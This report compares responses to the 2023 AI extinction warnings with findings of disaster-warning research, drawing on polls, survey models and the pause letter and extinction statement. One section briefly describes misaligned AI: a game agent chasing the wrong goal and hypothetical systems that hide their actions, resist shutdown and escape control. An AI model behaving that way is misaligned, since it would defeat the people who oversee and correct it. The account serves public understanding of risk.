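# How the public and governments have responded to warnings of AI catastrophe, compared with what disaster research predicts

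## What did the 2023 warnings say, and what is the puzzle about the response?

An AI catastrophe warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large share of humanity or permanently end human control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all raised this worry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. The warning reached a mass audience in spring 2023, when two American nonprofit organisations published short texts within ten weeks of each other. The signers included some of the most cited computer scientists alive and the heads of three companies building the most advanced systems.

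Governments and the public have since had about three and a half years to respond, and campaigners often complain that they have done little. Researchers who study floods, hurricanes and other disasters have long asked when people act on warnings. Their findings provide a basis for comparison with the response to AI.

### The March letter

The earlier text is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, which has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. About a week before the letter, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long and expensive computing run in which a model learns from data, so a pause would have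 delayed the next generation of systems and left existing ones in use.

The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every major developer. If the companies did not agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose it. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The letter also asked policymakers for measures including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to these requests in an institute release, saying the letter "wasn't just a warning; it proposed policies".

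The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, that the letter's call for a pause was directed at the very few developers able to train the models it covered. Anyone else could sign, and 31,810 people had done so by August 2026. The best-known signers listed by Akhil (2023) in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. Bengio and Russell had advised the institute's staff on the draft, while the other signers first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Before the institute tightened its checks, strangers added a few false names to the list as a prank or out of malice.

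Not everyone who signed the letter expected a catastrophe. The dangers it lists range from machine-made propaganda and the loss of jobs to nonhuman minds that replace people and the loss of control over civilisation, and only the last two fit the definition of an AI catastrophe warning. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signers to ask what they had meant, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The signers shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to alert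 regulators or the public. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample is small and self-selected, so the proportions are a poor guide to the signers as a whole, but it does show that some prominent people signed for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### The May statement

The second text is unambiguously about extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement, a single sentence of 22 words, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

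More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the March letter, but this time the signatories included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. They were two of the three researchers who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the methods on which current AI is based. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The organisers pointed out in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader from Meta had signed. The signatories they listed included the writers of the standard textbooks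 on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Bill Gates, who had declined to sign the March letter, signed the statement.

The organisers deliberately left any specific measure, deadline or addressee out of the sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". A short text could also unite experts who feared AI for different reasons and would have disagreed about remedies. The center's stated aims were modest. It wanted to make the gravest risks easier to discuss, and to show experts and the public how many respected people took those risks seriously.

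Two months after the sentence was released, the polling firm YouGov read it to 1,001 American voters, and 70% agreed with it, as Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Agreeing committed the respondents to very little, though, because they did not have to say what they would give up for this priority or which other priority should rank below it.

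### How AI could do such harm

People who issue these warnings have several different scenarios in mind, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sorts by cause. Someone might deliberately use AI to do harm, as terrorists would if they used it to help make a deadly pathogen. Companies or armies racing each other might hand decisions to AI systems sooner than is safe, until people no longer decide much that matters. A developer with poor safety practices might cause an accident. Or an AI system might pursue aims that nobody intended and escape human control.

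That last possibility is the furthest from everyday experience. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test what it has learned, which may not be what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay in the same spot during training, and when researchers moved it, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. A system is "misaligned" when its aims conflict with what its makers or users intend. This is harmless in a game, but the warnings concern a much more capable system that could conceal what it was doing, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut it down. To escape human control, such a system would need those abilities, a tendency to use them against human wishes, and a position from which it could do damage.

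Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring the systems would notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems then showed early signs of these abilities, but not enough to make loss of control possible.

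### The puzzle

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that ended on 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. One voter in four thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

Political scientists would call this a matter of salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, as distinct from whether it worries them when asked. Asking people to choose only two issues is a hard test, since a voter may fear several things and still vote on the price of food. Even so, one would expect people who think human extinction is likely to rank it higher than this. Salience also affects policy, because interest groups and institutions have more influence than voters over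 issues the public does not rank highly, as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

A warning is meant to prompt action as well as change opinion. Disaster researchers use the term "protective action" for anything a warned person or body does to avoid or reduce the harm, from evacuating a house to passing a law. Much of what happens after a warning falls short of that, so this report also uses a stricter term, "follow-through", for action after a warning that requires a sacrifice or binds someone, such as passing a law that lets a regulator fine AI companies. Follow-through excludes statements of concern, such as a minister telling a summit that AI is dangerous.

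The response to the 2023 warnings was already mixed one year after the March letter, when Aguirre (2024) reviewed it in *The Pause Letter*. No company had paused, and if anything the companies had sped up. But President Biden had ordered developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed a comprehensive law, the AI Act. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues came close to saying that little had followed from the warnings. They wrote that three years of prominent warnings had not mobilised the public, and that hardly anyone searched the web for "AI extinction". However, they were arguing for a different message, about jobs and children, and web searches are a poor guide to what legislators do.

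Not all of that was due to the warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute already listed the AI Act among the initiatives it had supported, so the law was under way before the letter could have had any effect. The Bletchley declaration was a promise to cooperate, which only expresses concern until someone funds it or is required to follow it.

Much more happened in 2025 and 2026. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their strongest models in 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, and a few jurisdictions began to make such voluntary practices legal requirements. In mid-2026 the institute's newsletter covered an AI safety bill in Illinois, an executive order on AI by President Trump and an appeal by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for the option of slowing down. More than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI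 far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. The share of American liberals who worry that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The claim that there has been "little follow-through" therefore needs checking, and the answer may differ between voters, governments and companies.

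Any gap that remains after checking has at least four possible explanations. Suppose a siren sounds in a coastal town and one family stays at home. They may be showing normalcy bias, the proposed tendency to keep expecting ordinary life despite evidence of a coming disaster. They may be reasonably sceptical because they remember earlier false alarms and know that the experts disagree. They may believe the siren but know of no road out of town, because the warning didn't tell them what to do. Or they may see their neighbours watering their gardens and conclude that the danger cannot be serious. In the case of AI, some of the people who gave the warning also carried on as usual. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement on extinction while their companies competed to build stronger systems.

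The family looks the same from the street in all four cases. A poll on top issues is limited in the same way, since it records that people have not acted but not why. The explanations differ in what would get the family to leave. Better evidence should persuade a reasonable sceptic, and a map should be enough for a family that only lacks a route. If the family is waiting for the neighbours to go, neither will help much until somebody on the street starts packing a car. Normalcy bias is harder to identify, because a family that ignores good evidence out of habit can look very much like one that had good reasons to doubt it.

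## What does disaster research predict that warned people will do?

Disaster researchers have studied families like the one in the coastal town since the 1950s. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), written for the American government's emergency agency, reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings and how people respond to them. Most people who hear a warning start by checking whether it is true. Officials often fear panic, or assume that people will promptly do as they are told, but neither happens much.

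### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Mileti and Sorensen divide the response into stages. People first have to hear the warning, and they may not, even when a siren is sounding. They then interpret it. The word "flood" makes one person imagine a wall of water and another imagine ankle-deep water, and a 50% chance sounds certain to some people and unlikely to others. Next they have to believe the warning and conclude that the danger would reach them or their family. They decide what to do only after that, and a missing pet can still delay a family that has decided to leave.

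Some people skip stages. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates for the chance to miss school, and an older woman who leaves only because her daughter insists. They present their model as a hypothesis. They assembled it from studies that each examined part of the process, and they knew of nobody who had tested the whole.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives a more detailed account, in which a warning is only one of the things that can start the process. People also respond to cues in their surroundings, such as the sight of a funnel cloud, and to social cues, which are things they see other people doing and take as evidence of whether a danger is real. Once people have received, noticed and understood this information, they form views about the threat, the protective actions open to them, and the other parties involved, such as governments,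 scientists, companies and the news media. Their views of these parties include how expert and trustworthy they are, and which of them is responsible for providing protection.

People then decide what to do by asking themselves a series of questions. Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to? Do I need to protect myself? What could I do? Which option is best? Do I have to do it now? People who cannot answer one tend to look for more information before going on to the next. Those who answer all of them may still be unable to leave if they have no car or no safe road.

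Much of the polling on AI concerns whether the threat is real. So does a survey by Kestin and Soares of the audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI. The median estimate of the risk, if AI development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and the estimates rose most among people who had known least about the subject. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. That is a large change for a single event, but only in beliefs about the threat. People convinced of the risk still have to find something to do about it, judge whether it would work, and decide whether it can wait.

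### Milling

Between hearing a warning and acting on it, people search for information, check it and talk with others, which disaster researchers call "milling". Milling happens whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it, according to the National Academies' review *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). Mileti and Sorensen conclude that checking is most people's first response to a warning, and perhaps their second and third. Telephone lines jam after an emergency broadcast because people ring their relatives to ask what they make of it and what they are going to do.

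Milling is useful because people come to understand and believe a warning largely by talking it over, but it takes time. Lindell and Perry point out that an ambiguous warning can lead people to keep searching for information and thinking until it is too late to act.

People search for information more actively when they think time is short. After the first ash and steam eruptions of Mount St. Helens, many people living nearby checked the radio four or more times a day. A hazard with no particular place or date gives people little reason to do this, and Lindell and Perry expect people in that position to monitor the situation passively until a threat becomes imminent or the disaster happens. According to the National Academies, people facing a hurricane act faster as landfall approaches, and the best lead time for a tornado warning is between 15 minutes and a little over half an hour. With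 much more notice than that, people are less likely to follow the advice promptly.

Hardly anyone searches the web for "AI extinction", but this might be true even if the public fully believed the 2023 warnings, because the warnings gave no date.

### Fear of the hazard and faith in the remedy

Lindell and Perry argue that whether people protect themselves from a hazard depends more on what they think of the protective action than on how much they fear the hazard. They draw on the theory of reasoned action, a psychological account of how attitudes lead to behaviour, which holds that people's attitude to an act predicts what they do better than their attitude to an object. For example, what people think of bolting their house to its foundations is a better guide to whether they will do it than how they feel about earthquakes.

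People are more likely to act on a warning if they believe the recommended action would reduce the danger, a belief known as response efficacy. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, cite earlier work in which household preparations for earthquakes correlated more strongly with how effective people thought the preparations were than with how much risk they perceived. *Addressing the climate change adaptation puzzle*, a review of research on adapting to climate change, names three strong predictors of what individuals do: the belief that an action will protect them, the belief that they can carry it out, and their emotional reaction to climate change.

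Emotion belongs on that list. *Application of Behavioral Theories to Disaster and Emergency Health Preparedness* summarises a tornado study of 715 people, in which those who often thought about tornadoes and remembered being afraid of them were more likely to have protected themselves. After the researchers controlled for these thoughts and feelings, people's estimates of the risk no longer predicted whether they had done so. People can evidently rate a risk as high without thinking about it often.

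Lindell and Perry still call perceived risk an important influence in most cases, and Ni, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness*, found the same pattern in 35 recent studies, with some exceptions. But a poll about how worried people are by AI measures only their attitude to the hazard. To predict what they will do, a pollster would also have to ask what they think of a specific act, such as writing to a legislator or voting for a candidate who wants to license AI companies, and whether they believe it would make any difference.

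Lindell and Perry also conclude that when people respond badly to a disaster, it is usually because they have inadequate information rather than because their thinking is faulty. In one of their examples, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings of a tornado that struck Saragosa, Texas, but many residents routinely listened to Spanish-language stations and never heard them. An observer who knew only that the warning had gone out and people had stayed put might have called them complacent.

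This is a judgement about a whole literature, and Lindell and Perry do not give a count of cases to support it. They also accept that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary, which is close to what others call normalcy bias. Still, their conclusion suggests finding out what people had heard and what anyone had told them to do before blaming a lack of response on how they think.

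### What 3,300 American households did

Wood and colleagues ran the fullest single test of these ideas. Between April 2007 and February 2008, they completed 3,300 telephone interviews, in English or Spanish, with a representative sample of households in the continental United States. The questions were mostly about terrorism, but the researchers counted preparations made for any reason. They asked about four kinds: making an emergency plan, storing supplies, buying things to make the household safer, and copying important documents. The average household had done 1.2 of the four.

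The researchers then used the 2,772 interviews with complete answers to build a path model, a set of linked equations that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with another when the other factors in the model are held constant. The final column below gives the direct link between each factor and the number of preparations.

| Factor | What the interviewers asked | Direct link |
|---|---|---|
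| Seeing others prepare | Do you know anyone who has done each of the four things? | 0.33 |
| Perceived effectiveness | How effective do you think each of them is? | 0.18 |
| Content of information received | Has information about each of them reached you without your looking for it? | 0.17 |
| Knowledge | How much do you know about preparing and protecting yourself? | 0.14 |
| Milling | Have you looked for information, understood it, thought about it and discussed it? | 0.09 |

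A link of 0.33 means that households one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above average in seeing others prepare were about a third of a standard deviation above average in preparing. Because the two scores had almost the same spread, respondents had made roughly a third of a preparation more, on average, for each additional kind they had seen among people they knew. The link for milling is less than a third as strong.

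Some factors also affected preparation through other factors. People who knew others who had prepared were more likely to think preparing was effective, and people who thought so prepared more. Hearing about preparedness from many sources was not directly linked to action, but it was linked to greater knowledge and more milling. Together, the factors accounted for 38% of the variation in how much households had prepared, which is respectable for a survey of this kind.

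Wood and colleagues conclude that campaigns should talk about what to do rather than how terrible the disaster would be, and that the best advocates are ordinary people who have already prepared. The advice may be right, but their model did not include perceived risk, so they could not test whether describing actions works better than describing dangers.

The figures have other weaknesses. The interviewers spoke to each household only once, so it is unclear whether people prepared before or after their friends did. People may prepare because their friends did, but they may also persuade their friends to prepare, or both may prepare because they live in the same hurricane zone. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and no one checked it. Only 35% of eligible households took part. The questions about acquaintances, effectiveness, information and behaviour all listed the same four items,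 which could itself have made each respondent's answers more alike.

Later research has not settled the matter. Only two of the 35 studies that Ni and colleagues reviewed followed people over time, and they report that social norms and informal support may hold preparation back. This need not contradict the finding about seeing others prepare. If people copy those around them, they should also be less likely to act when their neighbours do nothing. The response to AI warnings would then depend at least as much on what other people do as on how the warnings are worded.

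Living through a disaster may motivate people to prepare more than any factor in the model. Wood and colleagues cite older studies in which people felt at risk immediately after a disaster and became more willing to prepare. That willingness faded, typically within two years, as they came to feel as safe as before. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem, may therefore leave only a short time to act.

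### Officials hesitate too

This research treats governments mainly as senders of warnings, but they also receive them. When a forecaster or engineer tells a mayor about a danger, the mayor has to decide whether to pass the warning on. Mileti and Sorensen collected cases in which officials hesitated. As Hurricane Carla approached, a state government feared panic, so it declined to order a general evacuation and left the decision to local authorities. In 1965, officials in Crescent City, California, worried that the public would punish them if they ordered another evacuation and no tsunami came.

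Conflicting advice can also delay an evacuation. Before Hurricane Alicia in 1983, the local weather office told officials in Galveston, Texas, that the storm might turn towards the city, while the National Hurricane Center concentrated on a landfall further south. The officials played down the danger, and by the time the storm turned it was too late to evacuate. Money can affect evacuation decisions too. At Mount St. Helens, the authorities moved the boundaries of the evacuation zone, partly to split the cost of roadblocks between two counties and partly to keep businesses accessible.

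These officials had hours or weeks to decide about an evacuation, whereas a legislature may spend years on an AI law. But a minister faces some of the same pressures when some experts say AI could end humanity, others say it could not, and an industry warns about the cost of regulation. A minister could hesitate under these pressures without being unusually prone to ignore catastrophe.

### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

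Mileti and Sorensen argue that the basic principles of warning are the same for every hazard, though the details of planning differ. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that their results apply across hazards, because the results agree with earlier work on earthquakes and floods. The research also covers man-made hazards. *Returning Home after Decontamination?* reports that researchers first applied Lindell and Perry's model to a nuclear accident. They have since used it for chemical releases and city smog.

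Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out comparing AI warnings with disaster warnings either. In 1990, forecasters with 24 hours' notice could narrow a hurricane's landfall to about 300 miles of coast, and some 80% of the people they warned would escape serious effects. People act on warnings even when they will probably escape harm. But the forecasters could calculate that 80% because they had observed many hurricanes. There has been no AI catastrophe, so there is no record from which to calculate the odds, and there are no survivors to tell their neighbours what it was like.

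AI differs from a hurricane in other ways that disaster researchers consider important. Mileti and Sorensen classify hazards partly by how well experts can predict and detect them, how much notice the public gets, and whether the public can see the danger coming. The 2023 warnings specified no place or date. The public might also see no sign that a system was about to escape human control, which would make the danger less like a tornado in that respect and more like radiation.

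The remedies also differ. A family can drive away from a flood or store water for an earthquake, but it can't protect itself against human extinction. Almost everything that might help requires companies or governments to act, so a citizen can contribute only by voting, campaigning, giving money or putting pressure on them. *Returning Home after Decontamination?* describes Lindell and Perry's model as designed for collective risks, but households can still protect themselves individually against some risks that many people share. Lindell and Perry do list the need for other people's cooperation among the obstacles that might deter people from acting. The studies they reviewed found that such obstacles had little effect, but those studies mostly concerned cheap and easy measures. This research has hardly examined how people respond when the only effective measures need the cooperation of a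 whole country.

Climate change is more like AI in that households can do little about it alone. Van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg (2022), in *Relationships between climate change perceptions and climate adaptation actions*, found that people's perceptions of climate change were associated with supporting adaptation policies and looking for information, but only inconsistently with plans to act at home, such as installing a green roof. *From believing in climate change to adapting to climate change*, by the same researchers, identified a possible path in which believing in climate change leads people to perceive specific risks and feel able to deal with them, and then to intend to act. The path did not extend to actual behaviour. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests caution in interpreting AI polls, because support for a policy may be the easiest response to obtain.

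Long-term preparation is a closer match for AI than evacuation. Californians who live near a fault may hear that there is a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. Such a forecast sets no deadline, and Lindell and Perry report that procrastination is an even worse problem with earthquakes than with hurricanes. Ni and colleagues note that few households take precautions even when they recognise the need for them. Lindell and Perry also describe early research that attributed low preparation for earthquakes partly to a belief that the federal government was responsible for dealing with them. People who believe the same about AI are largely right, so they have a better excuse for leaving the matter to others.

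Earthquakes are still only a loose match for an AI catastrophe. They have happened before, they occur in known locations, and a household can prepare for one without waiting for Congress. Each of these differences should make action on AI less likely. Based on disaster research, we should therefore expect widespread agreement that AI is dangerous, some support for regulation, and little individual action that takes much money or effort. A gap between concern and action is normal for this type of hazard, so it is not by itself evidence that the public is in a special kind of denial.

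### Telling the four explanations apart

Telling the four explanations of that gap apart requires looking at who acts and what changes their behaviour. Different explanations can apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. For example, a voter may doubt the warning at first, then believe it but find nothing useful to do. The table shows what we would expect to observe if each explanation were the main reason for inaction.

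| Main reason for inaction | Among the public | Among governments | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | People who know the evidence and have a workable course of action still expect life to go on as usual. Strong new evidence changes little until harm is close or has happened. | Officials accept in their own assessments that the danger is serious, but budget and legislate as though it were not. | People revise their views when the evidence changes, or act once they have a useful step to take. |
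| Reasonable scepticism | People give low or uncertain estimates and can explain their doubts. Concern follows the evidence and the degree of expert agreement, and those who think catastrophe likely do more than those who doubt it. | Governments pay for research, testing and monitoring first, and adopt costly rules as the evidence improves. | People who think extinction likely do no more than people who doubt it, even when they have something effective to do. |
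| No action to take | Believers say that nothing they do would matter. Participation rises when someone offers a specific step that they expect to work. | General warnings produce declarations. Laws follow where someone has drafted a measure that officials think they can enforce. | Participation stays low after believers learn of an easy step that they agree would help. |
| Contradictory signals from others | People point to the companies, or to the calm of those around them, as a reason for doubt. Those who know someone who has acted are more likely to act. | Governments wait for rival countries and take reassurance from companies that keep building. They move after others have moved. | Visible, costly action by companies, other countries or acquaintances makes no difference. |

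## How worried are people about AI catastrophe, and how highly do they rank it?

Public concern about AI looks very different depending on whether pollsters mention it. Prompted questions name AI and ask how concerned people are about it or how much it matters to them. Unprompted questions let people answer in their own words, for example when asked to name the most important problem facing the country. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults in September 2026 were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. When Gallup asks its open question about the most important problem, about 1% of Americans mention technology of any kind. Quoting only one of these figures can exaggerate or understate public concern.

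### Worry when a pollster asks about it

Since shortly after the March 2023 letter, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults said they were very concerned and another 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, the total was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023).

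Concern then fell before partly recovering. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024 in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. So two years after the first warnings, slightly fewer Americans were worried about extinction than in the fortnight after the letter.

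Liberals later became much more worried about AI and conservatives did not, according to YouGov. The parties had been about level in August 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both sides had access to the same evidence about AI, so people may be taking their views partly from their political camp.

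Quinnipiac's 73% is well above any figure in the YouGov series. Of the 1,202 adults Quinnipiac polled between 24 and 27 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). News may explain some of the difference, because the poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a similar result. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day as the Common Dreams article and probably based on the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

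Wording probably explains some of the difference too. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, whereas YouGov asked about AI ending the human race. People can be concerned about a potential threat and still expect humanity to survive it.

When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so the 73% were not all thinking of a machine that escapes human control. Another comparison suggests that some of them were expressing a general worry about AI. In March 2026, before the September warnings, the pollster asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, and 38% were very concerned, according to its March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six months later, the same share was very concerned about human survival. The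 match may be a coincidence, since these were different samples in different months, but it is what one would expect if many people have one level of worry about AI and report it whatever the pollster asks.

Americans also expect more ordinary harms from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a panel, covering 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Respondents were asked what effect AI would have over ten years on 13 areas of life, which did not include extinction. They most often expected a negative effect on privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one (57% to 16%).

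People are also more pessimistic about society than about themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Disaster researchers treat believing a warning and concluding that the danger will reach you as separate steps. A worker can reasonably expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own. Extinction would include everyone who expects it, but it may feel just as remote to them.

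### How AI ranks against other issues

People are most likely to call AI important when a poll lets them choose as many issues as they like. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, did roughly this with 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October 2026, shortly before the congressional elections. EconoTimes reports that 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues, but about two-thirds did not name AI.

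Other pollsters found the same issues at the top that month. In a Pew Research Center report, *Economy Is Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Gallup surveyed registered voters between 1 and 19 October, and the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. EconoTimes adds that 30% of Gallup's voters called the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the war. Concern about data centres is a poor measure of concern about extinction, though, since voters may care about them because of electricity bills.

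AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between issues. The Argument let voters name only two issues in its poll of May and June 2026, and 6% picked AI. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Staff who see the issue this way have little reason to tell their employers that they could lose their seats over a vote on AI.

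Gallup's open question is the hardest test because respondents have to think of AI unprompted. Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and the nearest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Respondents can name more than one problem, so the percentages total well over 100. In the nine monthly surveys from November 2025 to July 2026, this category reached 1% in December and April and was below half a percent in the other seven, according to tables published in May (Gallup, 2026) and July (Gallup, 2026). It was 1% in both of the next two surveys in Gallup's trend table, and 30% of respondents in the later one named the government or poor leadership.

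The category is a rough measure of concern about AI. It includes complaints about technology that have nothing to do with AI, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment", which is counted in a different category. But correcting for these errors could not plausibly raise the 1% to anywhere near 73%.

The category covering the environment, pollution and climate change also scored 1% in the latest two surveys. Climate change has been the subject of decades of campaigning, treaties and legislation, so an issue can score almost nothing on this question and still lead to a great deal of policy. The question measures what is most on people's minds, which for most Americans in 2026 was money or politics.

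People who rank AI low may still want something done about it. Quinnipiac found in September that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given several options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found Americans in favour of slowing AI rather than stopping it. Politicians can ignore these opinions with little electoral risk if hardly anyone votes on them.

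### Outside the United States

Between March and October 2025, Gallup also put its open question to about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading answers. Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries. AI was nowhere near the top of the global list, although the fieldwork ended before the events of 2026.

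YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who saw AI as one of the main threats to human survival suddenly rose by ten points in 2023, the year of the warnings. YouGov had been asking the question for six years. After another week of warnings in September 2026, it published new results under the title *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. British worry therefore resembles American worry, but the British polls are better evidence than the American ones that concern jumped in 2023, because YouGov had results from before the warnings.

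### Do people who expect extinction rank AI higher?

Separate polls on worry and ranking can't show how worried people rank the issue. The Argument asked the same 3,008 registered voters about both, and three of its percentages let us work out the rest of a table comparing worry with ranking by subtraction.

| | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not a top-two issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI is likely to cause human extinction | 2% | 25% | 27% |
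| Do not think so | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among the 27% of voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction, roughly 7% rank AI as one of their top two issues (about 2% of all voters). Among the other 73%, between 5% and 6% do (4% of all voters). Believing that AI will probably end humanity appears to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

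The comparison is unreliable because the 2% is the difference between two rounded numbers. Before rounding, the 27% could have been between 26.5% and 27.5%, and the 25% between 24.5% and 25.5%, so the true overlap could be as small as 1% or as large as 3%. If it is 1%, only 4% of believers rank AI highly, compared with 6% or 7% of other voters. If it is 3%, 11% of believers do, compared with 3% to 5% of other voters. Believers might therefore be less likely than other voters to rank AI highly, or about three times as likely. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since the 7% represents only about 60 people.

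Despite these caveats, 89% of the voters who think extinction is likely leave AI out of their top two, even with the most favourable rounding.

The table also suggests that campaigners may gain little by concentrating on persuading people that the danger is real. If every American voter came to think extinction likely, and ranked AI as a top issue as often as current believers do, the share naming it would rise from 6% to about 7%, or to 11% on the most generous reading. New believers might behave differently, and the 93% of current believers who don't rank AI as a top issue may simply consider two other issues more urgent. But the calculation fits disaster research on households, which found that believing in a threat was only one of several steps towards acting on it.

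Only about a third of the 6% who rank AI highly think it likely to cause extinction, though rounding makes that fraction uncertain. Many of the voters who care most about AI are probably thinking of jobs, children or electricity prices. A politician could win them over without mentioning extinction.

### How firm are the beliefs?

All this assumes that 27% of voters really believe extinction is likely, and there are reasons to doubt that. It takes something like normalcy bias, or a lack of anything useful to do, to explain why someone who firmly expects AI to kill everyone would rank it below petrol prices. But no such explanation is needed for someone who ticked "likely" because it seemed the sensible answer and would have ticked something else the following week.

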